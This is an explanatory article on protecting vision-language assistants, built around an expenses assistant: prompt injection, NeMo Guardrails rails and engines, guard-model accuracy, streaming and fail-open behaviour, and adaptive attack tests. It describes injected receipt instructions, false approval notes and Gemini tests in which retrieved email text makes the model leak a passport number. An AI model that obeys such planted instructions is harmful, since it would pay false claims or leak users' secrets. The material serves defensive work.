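Parameterised queries stop text in a database from acting as a command, but a similar defence may not stop the text on a receipt from acting as an instruction to a model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C points out that parameterised queries rely on a database's formal rules for what is a command and what is a value. A language model has no such rules, and processes the developer's instructions and the receipt together.

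Developers can still label the parts. Microsoft's Spotlighting method, for example, places a special character between the words of an outside document and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. This makes attacks less likely to succeed, but the model's training doesn't guarantee that it will comply. The method is also harder to apply to a photograph, because software must extract the words printed on a receipt before it can put marks between them.

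Blocking known phrases does not solve the problem either, because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attack can succeed, and limiting the damage when one does. The tests by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this view, as revised attacks often succeeded against even the more resistant models. Better training may make such attacks succeed less often, but a low success rate in tests does not guarantee protection the way a parameterised query does.

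The controls on the model's output still work when the model has been fooled, but none of them checks whether the note is true. If the note reads "Finance approved this claim by phone", it contains no tags, links or invisible characters, so it reaches the manager unchanged. OWASP treats this as a separate risk, misinformation, which rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 list. Invicti reports that the security practitioners who voted on the list ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in OWASP's records of real incidents.

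## How do guardrail frameworks such as NeMo Guardrails work?

The note "Finance approved this claim by phone" has the right format and is safe to display, so only a check on its meaning could stop it. Such checks usually need a guard model. A guardrail framework controls when that model runs and how the system responds to its output.

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source framework from NVIDIA. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a proxy between the user and a language model, and called each configured check or rule a rail. Companies that use a model can't easily change which requests its maker trained it to refuse, but they can write their own rails and keep them if they switch to another model. Rebedea and colleagues advise combining rails with a model trained for safety, because rails alone are not a perfect solution.

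### One question about a hotel bill

Suppose an employee sends an expenses assistant a photograph of a hotel bill and asks, "Can I claim the minibar?" The assistant can search the company's expenses policy and submit claims. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes five types of rail, which run in this order.

| Rail | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The question and, with a vision check, the photograph | Pass, rewrite or reject the message |
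| Retrieval | Passages from the expenses policy | Remove or edit passages before the VLM reads them |
| Dialog | The meaning of the question and the conversation so far | Choose the next step, such as answering, refusing or running an action |
| Execution | The data going into and out of an action, such as submitting a claim | Control whether the action runs and check its result |
| Output | The VLM's answer | Pass, edit or block the answer |

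A developer can use any combination of these. Input and output rails do different jobs even when they use the same guard model. For example, an input rail may correctly approve an ordinary photograph of a hotel bill, but the VLM may then invent a minibar charge. Only an output rail could detect that error.

Rails that rewrite content replace it with text, so an input rail can mask a card number the employee typed, but this method is not suited to covering one in the photograph. Output rails skip any reasoning the VLM writes before its answer, so an application that stores or displays the reasoning needs another way to check it.

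### Colang, configuration files and custom actions

Developers write the rules for a conversation in Colang, a small language that NVIDIA designed for the framework. A rule for submitting claims might look like this:

```
define user ask to submit claim
  "Please file this receipt"
  "Can you claim this for me?"
  "Submit my hotel bill"

define flow submit claim
  user ask to submit claim
  $allowed = execute check_claim_limit
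  if $allowed
    execute submit_claim
    bot confirm claim
  else
    bot explain manager must approve
```

The phrase "ask to submit claim" is a canonical form, a short description of what a message means. If the employee writes "put this through, please", the framework finds the example sentences most similar to that message, adds them to a prompt, and has a language model write the canonical form. If the form matches a flow, the framework follows that flow. Otherwise, the language model generates the next step. In an example from the 2023 paper, an assistant with a flow for booking bus tickets should be able to generate a similar flow for flights.

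The steps of a flow are fixed, but a model decides whether the flow starts. Rebedea and colleagues tested this decision on 231 customer questions to a bank, covering 77 different requests. They found that each canonical form needed at least three example sentences for good results. Accepting near matches helped with some models because they worded the forms in many different ways.

In the flow above, `check_claim_limit` is a custom action, a Python function that the company writes. It can run ordinary code, including the checks on format and amounts described earlier. Built-in rails must return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the content. Older versions of the framework also accepted true or false, which was confusing because "true" meant "safe" for some actions and "blocked" for others. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* record that version 0.24.0 removed the true-or-false method.

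The other two files in the set-up are `config.yml`, which names the models and lists the rails to run, and `prompts.yml`, which contains the instructions for the guard models.

### The two engines

The framework can run a configuration on either of two engines. LLMRails is older and more flexible, and runs all five types of rail. IORails is faster. It runs input and output rails and can check tool calls, but leaves out dialog rails, retrieval rails and custom actions.

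NVIDIA is moving developers to IORails. In the documentation for version 0.25, it marks LLMRails and Colang 2.x, the newer form of the language, as deprecated and plans to remove them no earlier than version 0.27.0. NVIDIA now directs developers to create a `Guardrails` object, which uses IORails whenever that engine supports the configuration.

According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, as of November 2026, only the LLMRails engine runs safety checks on images. The page states that configurations with image checks will go to LLMRails automatically, but its conditions for choosing IORails do not mention images. To be certain that LLMRails is used, the developer can set `use_iorails=False`.

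Switching engines can also disable rules. When version 0.25 runs a configuration on IORails, it ignores any Colang dialog flows and displays a warning. The claim limit in the example above would then have no effect, so it should not be the company's only limit on payments.

### How the vision check reaches a decision

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails tutorial *Add Multimodal Content Safety Using a Vision Model* uses GPT-4o mini both to answer the user's question and as the guard model. The safety check has four steps.

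1. The framework sends the guard model the user's text and image, with a list of 12 categories of unsafe content, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm.
2. The guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line of its reply. If it writes "unsafe", it names the categories on the second line.
3. A parser, which is ordinary code, looks for certain words in the reply. It treats "unsafe" or "yes" as unsafe, and "safe" or "no" as safe.
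4. If the result is unsafe, the framework blocks the message and returns a refusal. If it is safe, the message goes to the VLM.

The tutorial uses a photograph of a handgun to show why the guard model needs both the text and the image. A question about the colour of the surface under the gun is meant to pass, but one about using "the item in the photo" to get a higher salary without working hard is meant to fail, even though its text mentions no weapon.

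The categories determine what the check looks for. A receipt with a printed instruction to report a higher total does not clearly belong to any of the 12, so the company would have to add a category for it. NVIDIA's own examples also use different lists. *Adding Safety Checks to Multimodal Data*, its tutorial for a related product, has a thirteenth category, indiscriminate weapons. The next section covers how often guard models apply such categories correctly.

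The "multimodal rails" in NVIDIA's *Multimodal Rails* documentation respond to events such as a user waving at an animated character. They do not check images for unsafe content, although the name may suggest that they do.

### Adding a check on the answer

According to the vision tutorial, the framework supports image checks on both input and output, but the tutorial's sample configuration, unchanged between June and October 2026, contains only an input check. A developer who copies it gets a system that checks the image and the question but returns the VLM's output unchecked.

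NVIDIA's *Content Safety* gives the name of the missing rail. With it, the relevant part of `config.yml` would be:

```
rails:
  input:
    flows:
      - content safety check input $model=vision_rails
  output:
    flows:
      - content safety check output $model=vision_rails
```

The developer must also add an entry named `content_safety_check_output $model=vision_rails` to `prompts.yml`, with instructions for the guard model and the name of a parser. If the entry is missing, the framework reports an error when it loads the configuration.

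With the extra rail, the guard model could block a threatening or sexual answer caused by an altered image, but it might not compare the answer with the photograph. NVIDIA describes the output rail as a check on text, and the tutorial has no sample prompt that includes both the image and the answer. Even a guard model that received both would pass a wrong total unless it was instructed to look for one, because none of the 12 safety categories covers wrong totals.

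### Streaming

Many assistants stream their answers, which means that text appears while the model is still writing. An output rail can't read an answer that isn't finished, so the framework divides it into chunks. Developers have to switch this on. In this example from NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the last three settings are the defaults:

```
streaming:
  enabled: True
  chunk_size: 200
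  context_size: 50
  stream_first: True
```

The guard model first reads tokens 1 to 200, then tokens 151 to 400. The 50 repeated tokens let it follow a sentence that crosses from one chunk to the next. The user receives each token only once.

With `stream_first: True`, the framework sends each chunk of text to the user before the guard model checks it. If the guard model finds a problem, the framework stops the answer and sends an error message, but it can't take back text it has already sent. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* leaves the application to deal with that text, for example by removing it from the screen.

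That may be acceptable when the risk is a rude sentence, but it is too late to stop a leak through an image address that contains confidential data, as the SearchLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed.

Setting `stream_first` to `False` makes the framework check each chunk before sending it. This delays every chunk, including the first words the user sees. If a later chunk shows that the whole answer was harmful, the user has already received the earlier chunks that passed.

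Chunk size affects both speed and accuracy. With the default settings, a 1,000-token answer needs five checks, and the guard model receives at most 250 tokens at a time, so it might miss a problem that depends on two passages further apart than that. With 50-token chunks, the user sees the first checked words sooner, but the same answer needs 20 checks, each with less context.

Masking is harder to combine with streaming, since the framework can't mask a card number that it has already sent. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, the framework rejects a configuration that streams answers through a rewriting rail unless `stream_first` is `False` and `context_size` is 0. It is simplest not to stream the expenses record, because the payment service can't do anything with a partial record.

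### When the check itself fails

A guard model may time out, return an error, or produce output the parser can't read. A system fails open if it then lets the content through, and fails closed if it holds it back. Failing open keeps the expenses system running during an outage but removes a protection, possibly at a moment an attacker has chosen. Failing closed delays honest claims until the guard model recovers or a manager reviews them.

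NeMo Guardrails has no single rule for this. In NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, the company explains that the behaviour depends on the engine, the rail and the outside service involved, and that developers must define it themselves for custom actions. The documented cases include these:

- **The verdict is empty.** The parser typically treats it as unsafe. This can happen when a guard model reasons at length and reaches its token limit before writing a verdict. The vision tutorial sets the limit at 200 tokens, which is enough for "safe" but might cause a reasoning model to block harmless photographs.
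- **A check crashes.** IORails blocks the content and returns an internal-error message. LLMRails also returns an internal-error response for ordinary failures.
- **A call to a model fails.** LLMRails passes the error to the application. IORails does the same if the error includes a status code from the model's provider.

In the last case, the outcome depends on the application's own code. If that code ignores errors and uses the record anyway, the expenses system fails open even though the framework reported the failure. Image checks run on LLMRails, so a failed call to a vision guard model can cause this problem.

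Before version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails could treat a content-safety verdict that it failed to parse as a pass. Its checking service could also report a pass when the requested rails were unable to run. NVIDIA fixed both faults, but they show why a developer should test whether a claim still goes through when the guard model is switched off or returns nonsense.

Mend, a security company, lets a request continue by default when one of its guardrails fails to run, and records the failure for the application to inspect. A strict setting raises an error instead. An integration with F5, another security company, lets NeMo Guardrails users choose between failing open (allowing the request) and failing closed (blocking it).

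### Measured speed and blocking rates

NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test of the whole framework on 215 text conversations with a chatbot that used Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about a company. A language model judged whether each reply followed the chatbot's policies, and NVIDIA recommends that people review some of those judgements.

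| Checks | Average response time | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chatbot's instructions | 0.91 seconds | 75.0% |
| Content safety on input and output | 1.29 seconds | 83.0% |
| The same, plus jailbreak detection | 1.36 seconds | 89.1% |
| The same, plus topic control | 1.44 seconds | 98.9% |

Running all the checks together added about half a second of latency and reduced the share of missed violations from 25% to 1.1%. NVIDIA wrote both the test and the framework. The published results do not include how often the checks blocked legitimate questions, which matters because a system could detect every violation by refusing everything.

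In a 2023 test by Rebedea and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo blocked 93% of harmful requests by itself and close to 99% with input and output rails. The rails also blocked 2% of helpful requests.

An outside test gives some idea of how the framework handles prompt injection. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax* (March 2026), the blogger zihaoliu ran 500 text prompts through each of three set-ups, all using Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used GPT-5 to judge the replies.

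| Set-up | Injections in emails and documents that succeeded | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions only | 28.9% | 0% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 10.5% | 0% |
| Guardrails AI | 31.0% | 2.5% |

Guardrails AI is another open-source framework, but this test used only a small part of it. The set-up required the model to add a field to its answer stating whether the request was safe. When an injection succeeded, the model marked the request as safe in the correct format. This result illustrates the limits of format checks but provides little evidence about the framework's other features.

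The perfect score on harmless questions might not hold for a company's own customers. Many of the test questions were technical ones with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and the instructions for the NeMo checks specifically allowed words with a double meaning. Customers might ask harmless questions that the instructions do not anticipate.

NeMo Guardrails added 443 milliseconds to the median response time, a difference that was not statistically significant. It used 65% more tokens because each request needed three model calls instead of one. The test prompts ran one at a time, 40 seconds apart, so delays could be longer on a busy service.

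None of these tests used images. A vision guard model has to process the picture as well as the text, which may take longer, so the half-second in NVIDIA's test may not apply to photographs of receipts.

IORails can reduce the delay by starting the main model while the input check is still running and discarding the answer if the check fails. This wastes tokens on blocked requests, and it is unavailable for image checks as long as they depend on LLMRails.

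### Checks on tool calls, and other frameworks

On IORails, an answer that contains only a tool call skips the output rails because it has no text for them to check. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a separate rail that compares the call with the tools the developer has declared. This rail blocks calls to unknown tools, such as `delete_database`, and calls whose arguments do not fit the tool's schema. The check needs no model and fails closed.

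A call to pay $93.60 instead of $43.60 would pass, because both are valid numbers. The framework also offers rules for individual tools, written as patterns or short formulas, and a guard model that reviews each call. A formula could reject any payment of $100 or more. These checks run only on IORails and image checks run only on LLMRails, so an assistant that needs both would have to divide the work between two configurations or check its tool calls in other code.

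Developers should also confirm that the tool checks are active. NVIDIA warns that a misspelt rail name can make the framework fall back to LLMRails, which does not run those checks, and that the only sign of this is a line in a log. Setting `require_iorails=True` makes the program stop with an error at startup instead.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a cloud service, divides these jobs differently. It checks every prompt before it reaches the model and every response afterwards, and a company can require it for all model calls in its account. Amazon notes that these checks don't cover tool calls or data from outside sources, so developers need to validate those separately.

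Google Cloud lets developers block listed words and patterns in the user's input, the agent's response or both, and offers three levels of safety filtering. For Java applications, Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* describes checks on a tool's inputs and outputs. These checks can also limit how often the model uses a tool, which would help against a series of false $99 claims in the expenses system.

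A service that checks prompts and responses may not check the images in them. A developer can test this by sending a harmless question with a photograph that the service should block, and then sending a harmless photograph that causes an unsafe answer.

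## How accurately do guard models judge replies about images?

A guardrail framework acts on its guard model's verdict, so a wrong verdict makes it block a good answer or pass a harmful one, even when every setting is correct. Several guard models can now process the user's request, the image and the reply together, but most published figures on their accuracy come from the models' developers.

### Precision, recall, F1 and false alarms

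A guard model can pass a harmful reply or flag a harmless one. Researchers use four measures to describe how often this happens:

precision = harmful replies flagged / all replies flagged

recall = harmful replies flagged / all harmful replies

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

false-alarm rate = harmless replies flagged / all harmless replies

F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a guard that does well on only one of them gets a low score. The F1 scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

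Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision outputs its verdict in the same format as the guard model in NVIDIA's vision tutorial, using a list of 13 harm categories. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested it on Meta's internal data in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*.

| Model and task | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, requests | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3 | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, replies | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8 | 1.6% |
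| GPT-4o, replies | 57.9% | 78.8% | 66.7 | 24.3% |

Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than a third of the harmful requests but fewer than one in ten of the harmful replies. The researchers explain that requests about images are often ambiguous. If someone sends a photograph of several objects and asks how to buy "this", the right verdict depends on which object they mean. The researchers recommend checking the reply in such cases. Some of GPT-4o's false alarms may be refusals to classify an item, which the researchers counted as "unsafe" verdicts.

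### Classifiers and reasoning guards

Most guard models are either classifiers, which return a score or a one-word verdict, or reasoning guards, which write an explanation first.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, a classifier with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It reaches a verdict in four steps and writes no text.

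1. A vision-language model reads the request, the image and the reply, and summarises them as one list of numbers, h.
2. A small added component compares h with six reference lists that it learned in training, two for safe replies and four for harmful ones. Each comparison gives a similarity between −1 and 1.
3. The component combines the similarities for each group into a score, z = log(average of exp(similarity / 0.2)).
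4. It converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the reply is harmful:

   p = 1 / (1 + exp(z_safe − z_harm))

If a reply has a similarity of 0.5 to every harmful reference and 0.3 to every safe one, the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, so p is about 0.73. Software that flags any p above 0.5 would flag this reply, but a developer could choose a higher threshold.

A reasoning guard writes a few hundred tokens about the request and the reply before giving its verdict. A manager who reviews a blocked answer can read this explanation, but the verdict takes much longer because the model has to run once for every token.

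A newer design, Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), replaces the separate guard model with a small classifier added to the VLM. The classifier reads the VLM's internal calculations as it processes the request and writes each token of the reply. On a model with 122 billion parameters, this added only 0.82% to 2.26% to the running time. When added to a smaller VLM, the classifier had an average F1 of 74.1 on requests with images, compared with 47.4 for Llama Guard 4. Adding such a classifier requires access to the VLM's internal calculations, which the makers of commercial models do not normally provide.

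### How GuardReasoner-VL learned to explain its verdicts

In *GuardReasoner-VL*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning guards with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They collected about 123,000 examples labelled as harmful or harmless, of which roughly 64,000 were text alone, 46,000 were text with an image, and 13,000 were images alone. Given each example and its correct labels, GPT-4o wrote step-by-step reasons for the labels. The guards then learned to produce both the reasons and the labels.

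In the next stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. They ran the guard four times on every example and kept those it got wrong all four times. They also merged the texts and images of some of these examples in pairs, and labelled a merged example harmful if either part was. The merged examples were meant to teach the guard to find something harmful among mostly harmless material.

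The guard received half a point for labelling the request correctly and half for labelling the reply correctly, provided its output was in the right format. When it was wrong, it lost fewer points if its reasoning was longer, up to a limit. Lowering this limit produced a version called Eco, which writes about 13% fewer tokens and is slightly less accurate on average.

In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video and audio, with 181,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, the second stage, they kept the examples on which the guard was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They penalised long explanations only when both labels were correct. In the 3-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning cut the average output from 278 tokens to 177 and raised F1 on replies from 71.5 to 72.8.

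### ResponseGuard against GuardReasoner-VL

Na trained ResponseGuard on the examples Liu and colleagues had collected, but discarded the written reasons. Na compared guards on six public sets of replies, running ResponseGuard and a second classifier, SmolGuard, and using published scores for the others.

| Guard | F1, text only | F1, with images | F1, all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResponseGuard 2B | 79.71 | 71.60 | 77.31 |
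| GuardReasoner-VL 3B Eco | 79.31 | 72.01 | 77.14 |
| SmolGuard 2B | 78.59 | 72.16 | 76.69 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 78.83 | 71.19 | 76.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 59.28 | 41.43 | 54.01 |

The top four are nearly tied. ResponseGuard leads the standard 3B reasoning guard by 0.75 points and the Eco version by 0.17. Na built ResponseGuard, and the comparison leaves out the 7B version of GuardReasoner-VL, which scored 77.58 on the same six sets when Liu and colleagues tested it.

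Only one of the six sets contains images. It supplies 3,282 of the 11,119 replies, so about 70% of the overall score comes from text alone. On the image set, ResponseGuard came third.

ResponseGuard is much faster than GuardReasoner-VL. On the same graphics processor, it reached a verdict in 68 milliseconds, while GuardReasoner-VL took about 10 seconds. An image adds 88 milliseconds, so ResponseGuard would take roughly 160 milliseconds to check an answer about a hotel bill. A faster processor would shorten both models' times, but GuardReasoner-VL would still have to generate around 238 tokens before giving a verdict.

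### Whether the explanation improves the verdict

When Na had GuardReasoner-VL regenerate its explanations for the same items, the verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Verdicts with longer explanations were no more accurate. These results suggest that the verdict is usually determined before the guard writes its reasons. If so, managers can't rely on the explanation to learn why the guard blocked an answer. Training may have encouraged this, because GPT-4o already had the correct labels when it wrote the training explanations.

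Training on explanations can still help. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained the same model once with labels alone and once with labels plus written critiques. The critiques raised average F1 from 75.7 to 77.2 on text and from 74.0 to 75.2 on images. On two tests that combined a question with video or audio, the version trained with critiques was more accurate than the original model, and the version trained on labels alone was less accurate.

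That comparison is cleaner than Na's, which is between ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL, two guards built on different models. However, the cleaner comparison's image test used pictures without replies, so it does not settle the question for replies about images.

The reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL 3B, also did better in Na's tests of users' requests, scoring 78.71 to ResponseGuard's 75.91. Most of the gap came from the two test sets with images. Na suggests using a classifier for every reply and reserving the reasoning guard for requests whose intent is unclear. A system that must justify its decisions could generate an explanation later, on request.

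### Why images are harder

ResponseGuard's average precision fell from 81.7% on the text sets to 67.7% on the sets with images. Its recall fell less, from 87.1% to 81.9%. It therefore mostly erred by flagging too much, and about one in three of its flags on the image sets was wrong.

Llama Guard 3 Vision had the opposite problem. On a set of harmful and harmless images with no accompanying text, it missed almost everything harmful, so its F1 was only 0.48 out of 100. In the OmniGuard tests, it marked every picture in three other sets as safe. It was still right 64.2% of the time because most of the pictures were safe, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a guard.

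Chi and colleagues warned that Llama Guard 3 Vision is not designed to judge images on their own. It is meant to judge replies about images, but it scored only 41.43 on that task too in Na's table. It also accepts only one image at a time and rescales it to four pieces of 560 by 560 pixels, so it might miss small print on a long receipt.

Na hypothesises that the vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, limits both ResponseGuard and GuardReasoner-VL. Developers often freeze the encoder, leaving it unchanged while they train the rest of the model. If the encoder loses details that matter for safety, neither a better classifier nor a longer explanation can recover them.

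Some measurements fit this idea. When GuardReasoner-VL produced its verdict, only about 6% of its attention (the weight placed on each part of the input) was on the image, compared with 47% if attention had been spread evenly. A simple test on the guard's internal numbers also separated harmful from harmless items less well for images than for text.

But Na did not train a version with an unfrozen encoder, so the hypothesis remains untested. Adding a trainable visual component to ResponseGuard did not improve its overall score. Liu and colleagues write that the first stage of training GuardReasoner-VL adjusted all the model's parameters, so its encoder was not frozen unless they made an exception for it.

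Guards may also rely on the wrong evidence. In *Omni-UBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, on requests in text, images, audio and video. In one test, they replaced the requests' content with placeholders such as blank pictures, which should always count as safe. In another, they paired harmless pictures with wording common in attacks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The dedicated guards raised many false alarms in both tests. An employee who photographs a page of instructions and asks for the steps might trigger a similar false alarm.

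### Other guards on other tests

Three other guards scored higher than older models, according to their makers, but the tests differed, so only the two scores within each row of this table are comparable.

| Guard | Test | F1 | Another model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | Replies about images, from SPA-VL | 70.6 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B: 63.4 |
| ProGuard 7B | Replies about images, from BeaverTails-V | 83.1 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B: 66.1 |
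| OmniGuard 7B | Images alone, from three sets | About 75 | GPT-4o: 66.3 |

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained *ProGuard* on 87,000 examples, split almost equally between text, images, and text with images. They used only reinforcement learning, with no model-written explanations to imitate, and the guard writes about 52 tokens of reasoning. BeaverTails-V also supplied some of the training data. They removed near-duplicates, but ProGuard may still have had an advantage over guards not trained on similar material.

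Two scores on a test with the same name are not necessarily comparable. GuardReasoner-VL 3B scored 71.2 on SPA-VL replies in its makers' paper and 63.1 in the GuardReasoner-Omni paper. Scores also vary between tests. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 on replies about images is 41.4 on SPA-VL, 66.6 on BeaverTails-V and 93.8 on Meta's own data. These tests use different examples and definitions of harm, so a company should test a guard on its own images and replies.

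The rankings also change quickly. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) reports that, of the models tested on all 32 tasks in GuardReasoner-Omni's suite, a guard called PerceptGuard had the highest average scores on both requests and replies. It also flagged fewer harmless inputs.

### Stopping an answer while it streams

ResponseGuard is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence, whereas NeMo Guardrails checks chunks of 200 tokens by default. Na fed it harmful answers one sentence at a time and stopped an answer if p reached 0.5. The guard interrupted 95.0% of the answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. Half of the interruptions came within the first 7% of the answer.

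The guard also interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Repeated checks probably contribute, because the guard runs again after every sentence and can raise a false alarm each time. If the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of only 3.3% per check would stop 28.5% of harmless ten-sentence answers (1 − 0.967¹⁰ ≈ 0.285). The actual checks are not independent, because each one rereads the earlier sentences.

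### When harmful answers are rare

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, of which 1% are harmful, and the guard performs as it did in Na's streaming test.

| | Stopped | Finished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | 2,822 | 7,078 | 9,900 |
| All answers | 2,917 | 7,083 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,917 answers the guard stops are harmful, a precision of about 3%. The guard reduces the share of harmful answers among those that finish from 1% to about 0.07%, but more than a quarter of users with ordinary questions lose their answer.

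A lower false-alarm rate greatly improves precision. With the rates Chi and colleagues measured on replies, a guard would catch about 92 of the 100 harmful answers and flag about 158 harmless ones, for a precision of 37%. The same rates gave a precision of 96.1% in Meta's test because harmful replies made up about 30% of the data, judging from the published figures. Harmful answers from an expenses assistant may be much rarer than 1%, which would reduce precision further.

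A developer can use the same calculation to set a target false-alarm rate. If a guard catches 95 of the 100 harmful answers, most of its stops will be wrong once it raises more than 95 false alarms. With 9,900 harmless answers, the false-alarm rate therefore has to stay below 1%.

### Thresholds and uncertain cases

Raising the threshold makes the guard interrupt fewer answers, both harmful and harmless. When Na raised it from 0.5 to 0.56, the guard still interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers, but Na does not report how many harmless ones it interrupted, so a developer cannot tell whether the change was worthwhile.

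For services that need few false alarms, Na suggests setting the false-alarm rate first, for example at 1%, and then choosing the threshold that achieves it. This works poorly with GuardReasoner-VL because 99.8% of its scores are practically 0 or 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it keeps only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard's scores are more spread out, but Na gives no recall figure for it at that rate.

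ResponseGuard's confidence scores are also fairly well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.3 percentage points, and a simple adjustment reduced it to 1.5.

This calibration holds only for data with a similar share of harmful replies. Suppose half the replies in a test are harmful, and a score of 0.8 correctly means odds of 4 to 1 that a reply is harmful. If only 1% of real replies are harmful, the odds before scoring are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. Developers therefore need to recalibrate the scores on their own traffic before treating them as probabilities.

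The software can also leave uncertain cases to someone else. When Na set aside the half of cases in which ResponseGuard was least confident, the error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the rest. On images, it fell from 20.1% to 8.4%.

Half of 10,000 answers is too many for a person to review. A system could send the uncertain ones to a slower reasoning guard first and pass only the hardest to a person. PGuard supports a similar arrangement, in which its built-in classifier checks everything and an outside reasoning guard examines what the classifier flags. A 10-second delay hardly matters for an expenses claim awaiting payment, but it would be annoying during a conversation.

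### False answers and dangerous instructions

These benchmarks measure whether a guard agrees with labels for harmful content, such as threats, hate or help with a crime. A wrong total is not harmful in this sense, so allowing one does not count as an error by the guard.

A few of the categories in Llama Guard 3 Vision's list involve facts, such as defamation and false information about elections. Chi and colleagues note that judging these may require up-to-date knowledge, and recommend more complex systems for uses where mistakes in these categories matter a lot. The list also covers medical advice, but a guard that recognises the topic may still not notice that the VLM has misread a dose.

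A category can also conflict with an application's purpose. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to flag any reply that tries to identify a real person from a photograph, whether or not the name is right. If a company used a VLM to match staff photographs to names, the guard model would flag even the correct matches.

The danger of a reply can also depend on the system that receives it. "Approve all pending claims" is harmless in a chat window, but a payment service might act on it and pay every false claim in the queue. "Move the arm 40 centimetres to the left" is safe for a robot to follow only if nobody is in the way. A guard that receives only the conversation and the image has no information about which claims are pending or what the software is allowed to do, and the image may not show where people are now. Liu and colleagues caution that GuardReasoner-VL may perform poorly when a computer-use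 agent encounters an attack hidden in its environment, such as an instruction on a web page, and they leave guards for such agents to future work.

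## How much do filters still stop when attackers adapt?

The accuracy figures for guard models come from fixed collections of examples, but an attacker can write new ones. If the expenses system rejects a receipt with a hidden instruction, the attacker can keep rewording the instruction and submitting new receipts until one gets through or somebody at the company notices.

### Attack success rate and three kinds of test

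Researchers usually report an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts that produce the harmful result / all attempts

The measured attack success rate depends on what counts as a harmful result, which might be a slightly wrong description or an exact payment command. It also depends on how testers count attempts. Some count each attempt separately, while others allow, say, 15 attempts per target and count the target as broken if any of them works. A 2% success rate per attempt is therefore much worse for the defender than 2% after 15 attempts.

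The simplest test runs a fixed set of known attacks against every model. It takes few resources and is repeatable, so it suits comparisons between versions. In an adaptive test, a person or program revises the attacks in response to the defence being tested. In open red-teaming, many people attack the system in any way they can think of, which can reveal kinds of attack the developers did not expect.

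A low rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of how a filter will do on the other two tests. A filter that could recognise only 100 stored attacks would score a perfect 0% on them but stop no others. Stored attacks also tend to be ones that worked on older models, and the developer may have trained the new model on similar examples.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly addresses this problem in its fixed tests for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. Half the prompts came from a program for generating attacks that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, but nobody had revised those prompts to work against this model.

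Adaptive tests have limits too. A low rate means only that one attacker, with one budget, rarely succeeded.

### Google's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models. In the main scenarios, an assistant can use a person's email or calendar, and the conversation contains a secret such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of an email or a meeting, and the text the assistant retrieves contains an instruction to pass on the secret. An attack succeeds only if the model issues a working function call containing the correct secret.

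The attacker does not know the secret or the earlier conversation. Three automated attackers therefore developed their instructions on one set of invented conversations and were tested on others. In every scenario, at least one attacker succeeded more than 70% of the time against Gemini 2.0 with no defences. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

The researchers then added eight defences, one at a time. Four changed the prompt, for example by marking the outside text, and four tried to detect attacks. For each of the 24 combinations of defence and attacker, they compared adaptive attacks, which were developed against the defence, with attacks developed on the undefended model. The adaptive attacks did at least as well in 16 combinations.

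In the other eight, the older attacks did better. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences left the model vulnerable but gave the attacking program too little useful feedback to improve its wording. Developers therefore need to test against both the older attacks and those that adapt.

One of the detectors flagged text to which a language model assigned a low probability. Even with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attackers wrote ordinary sentences, which generally don't have a low probability.

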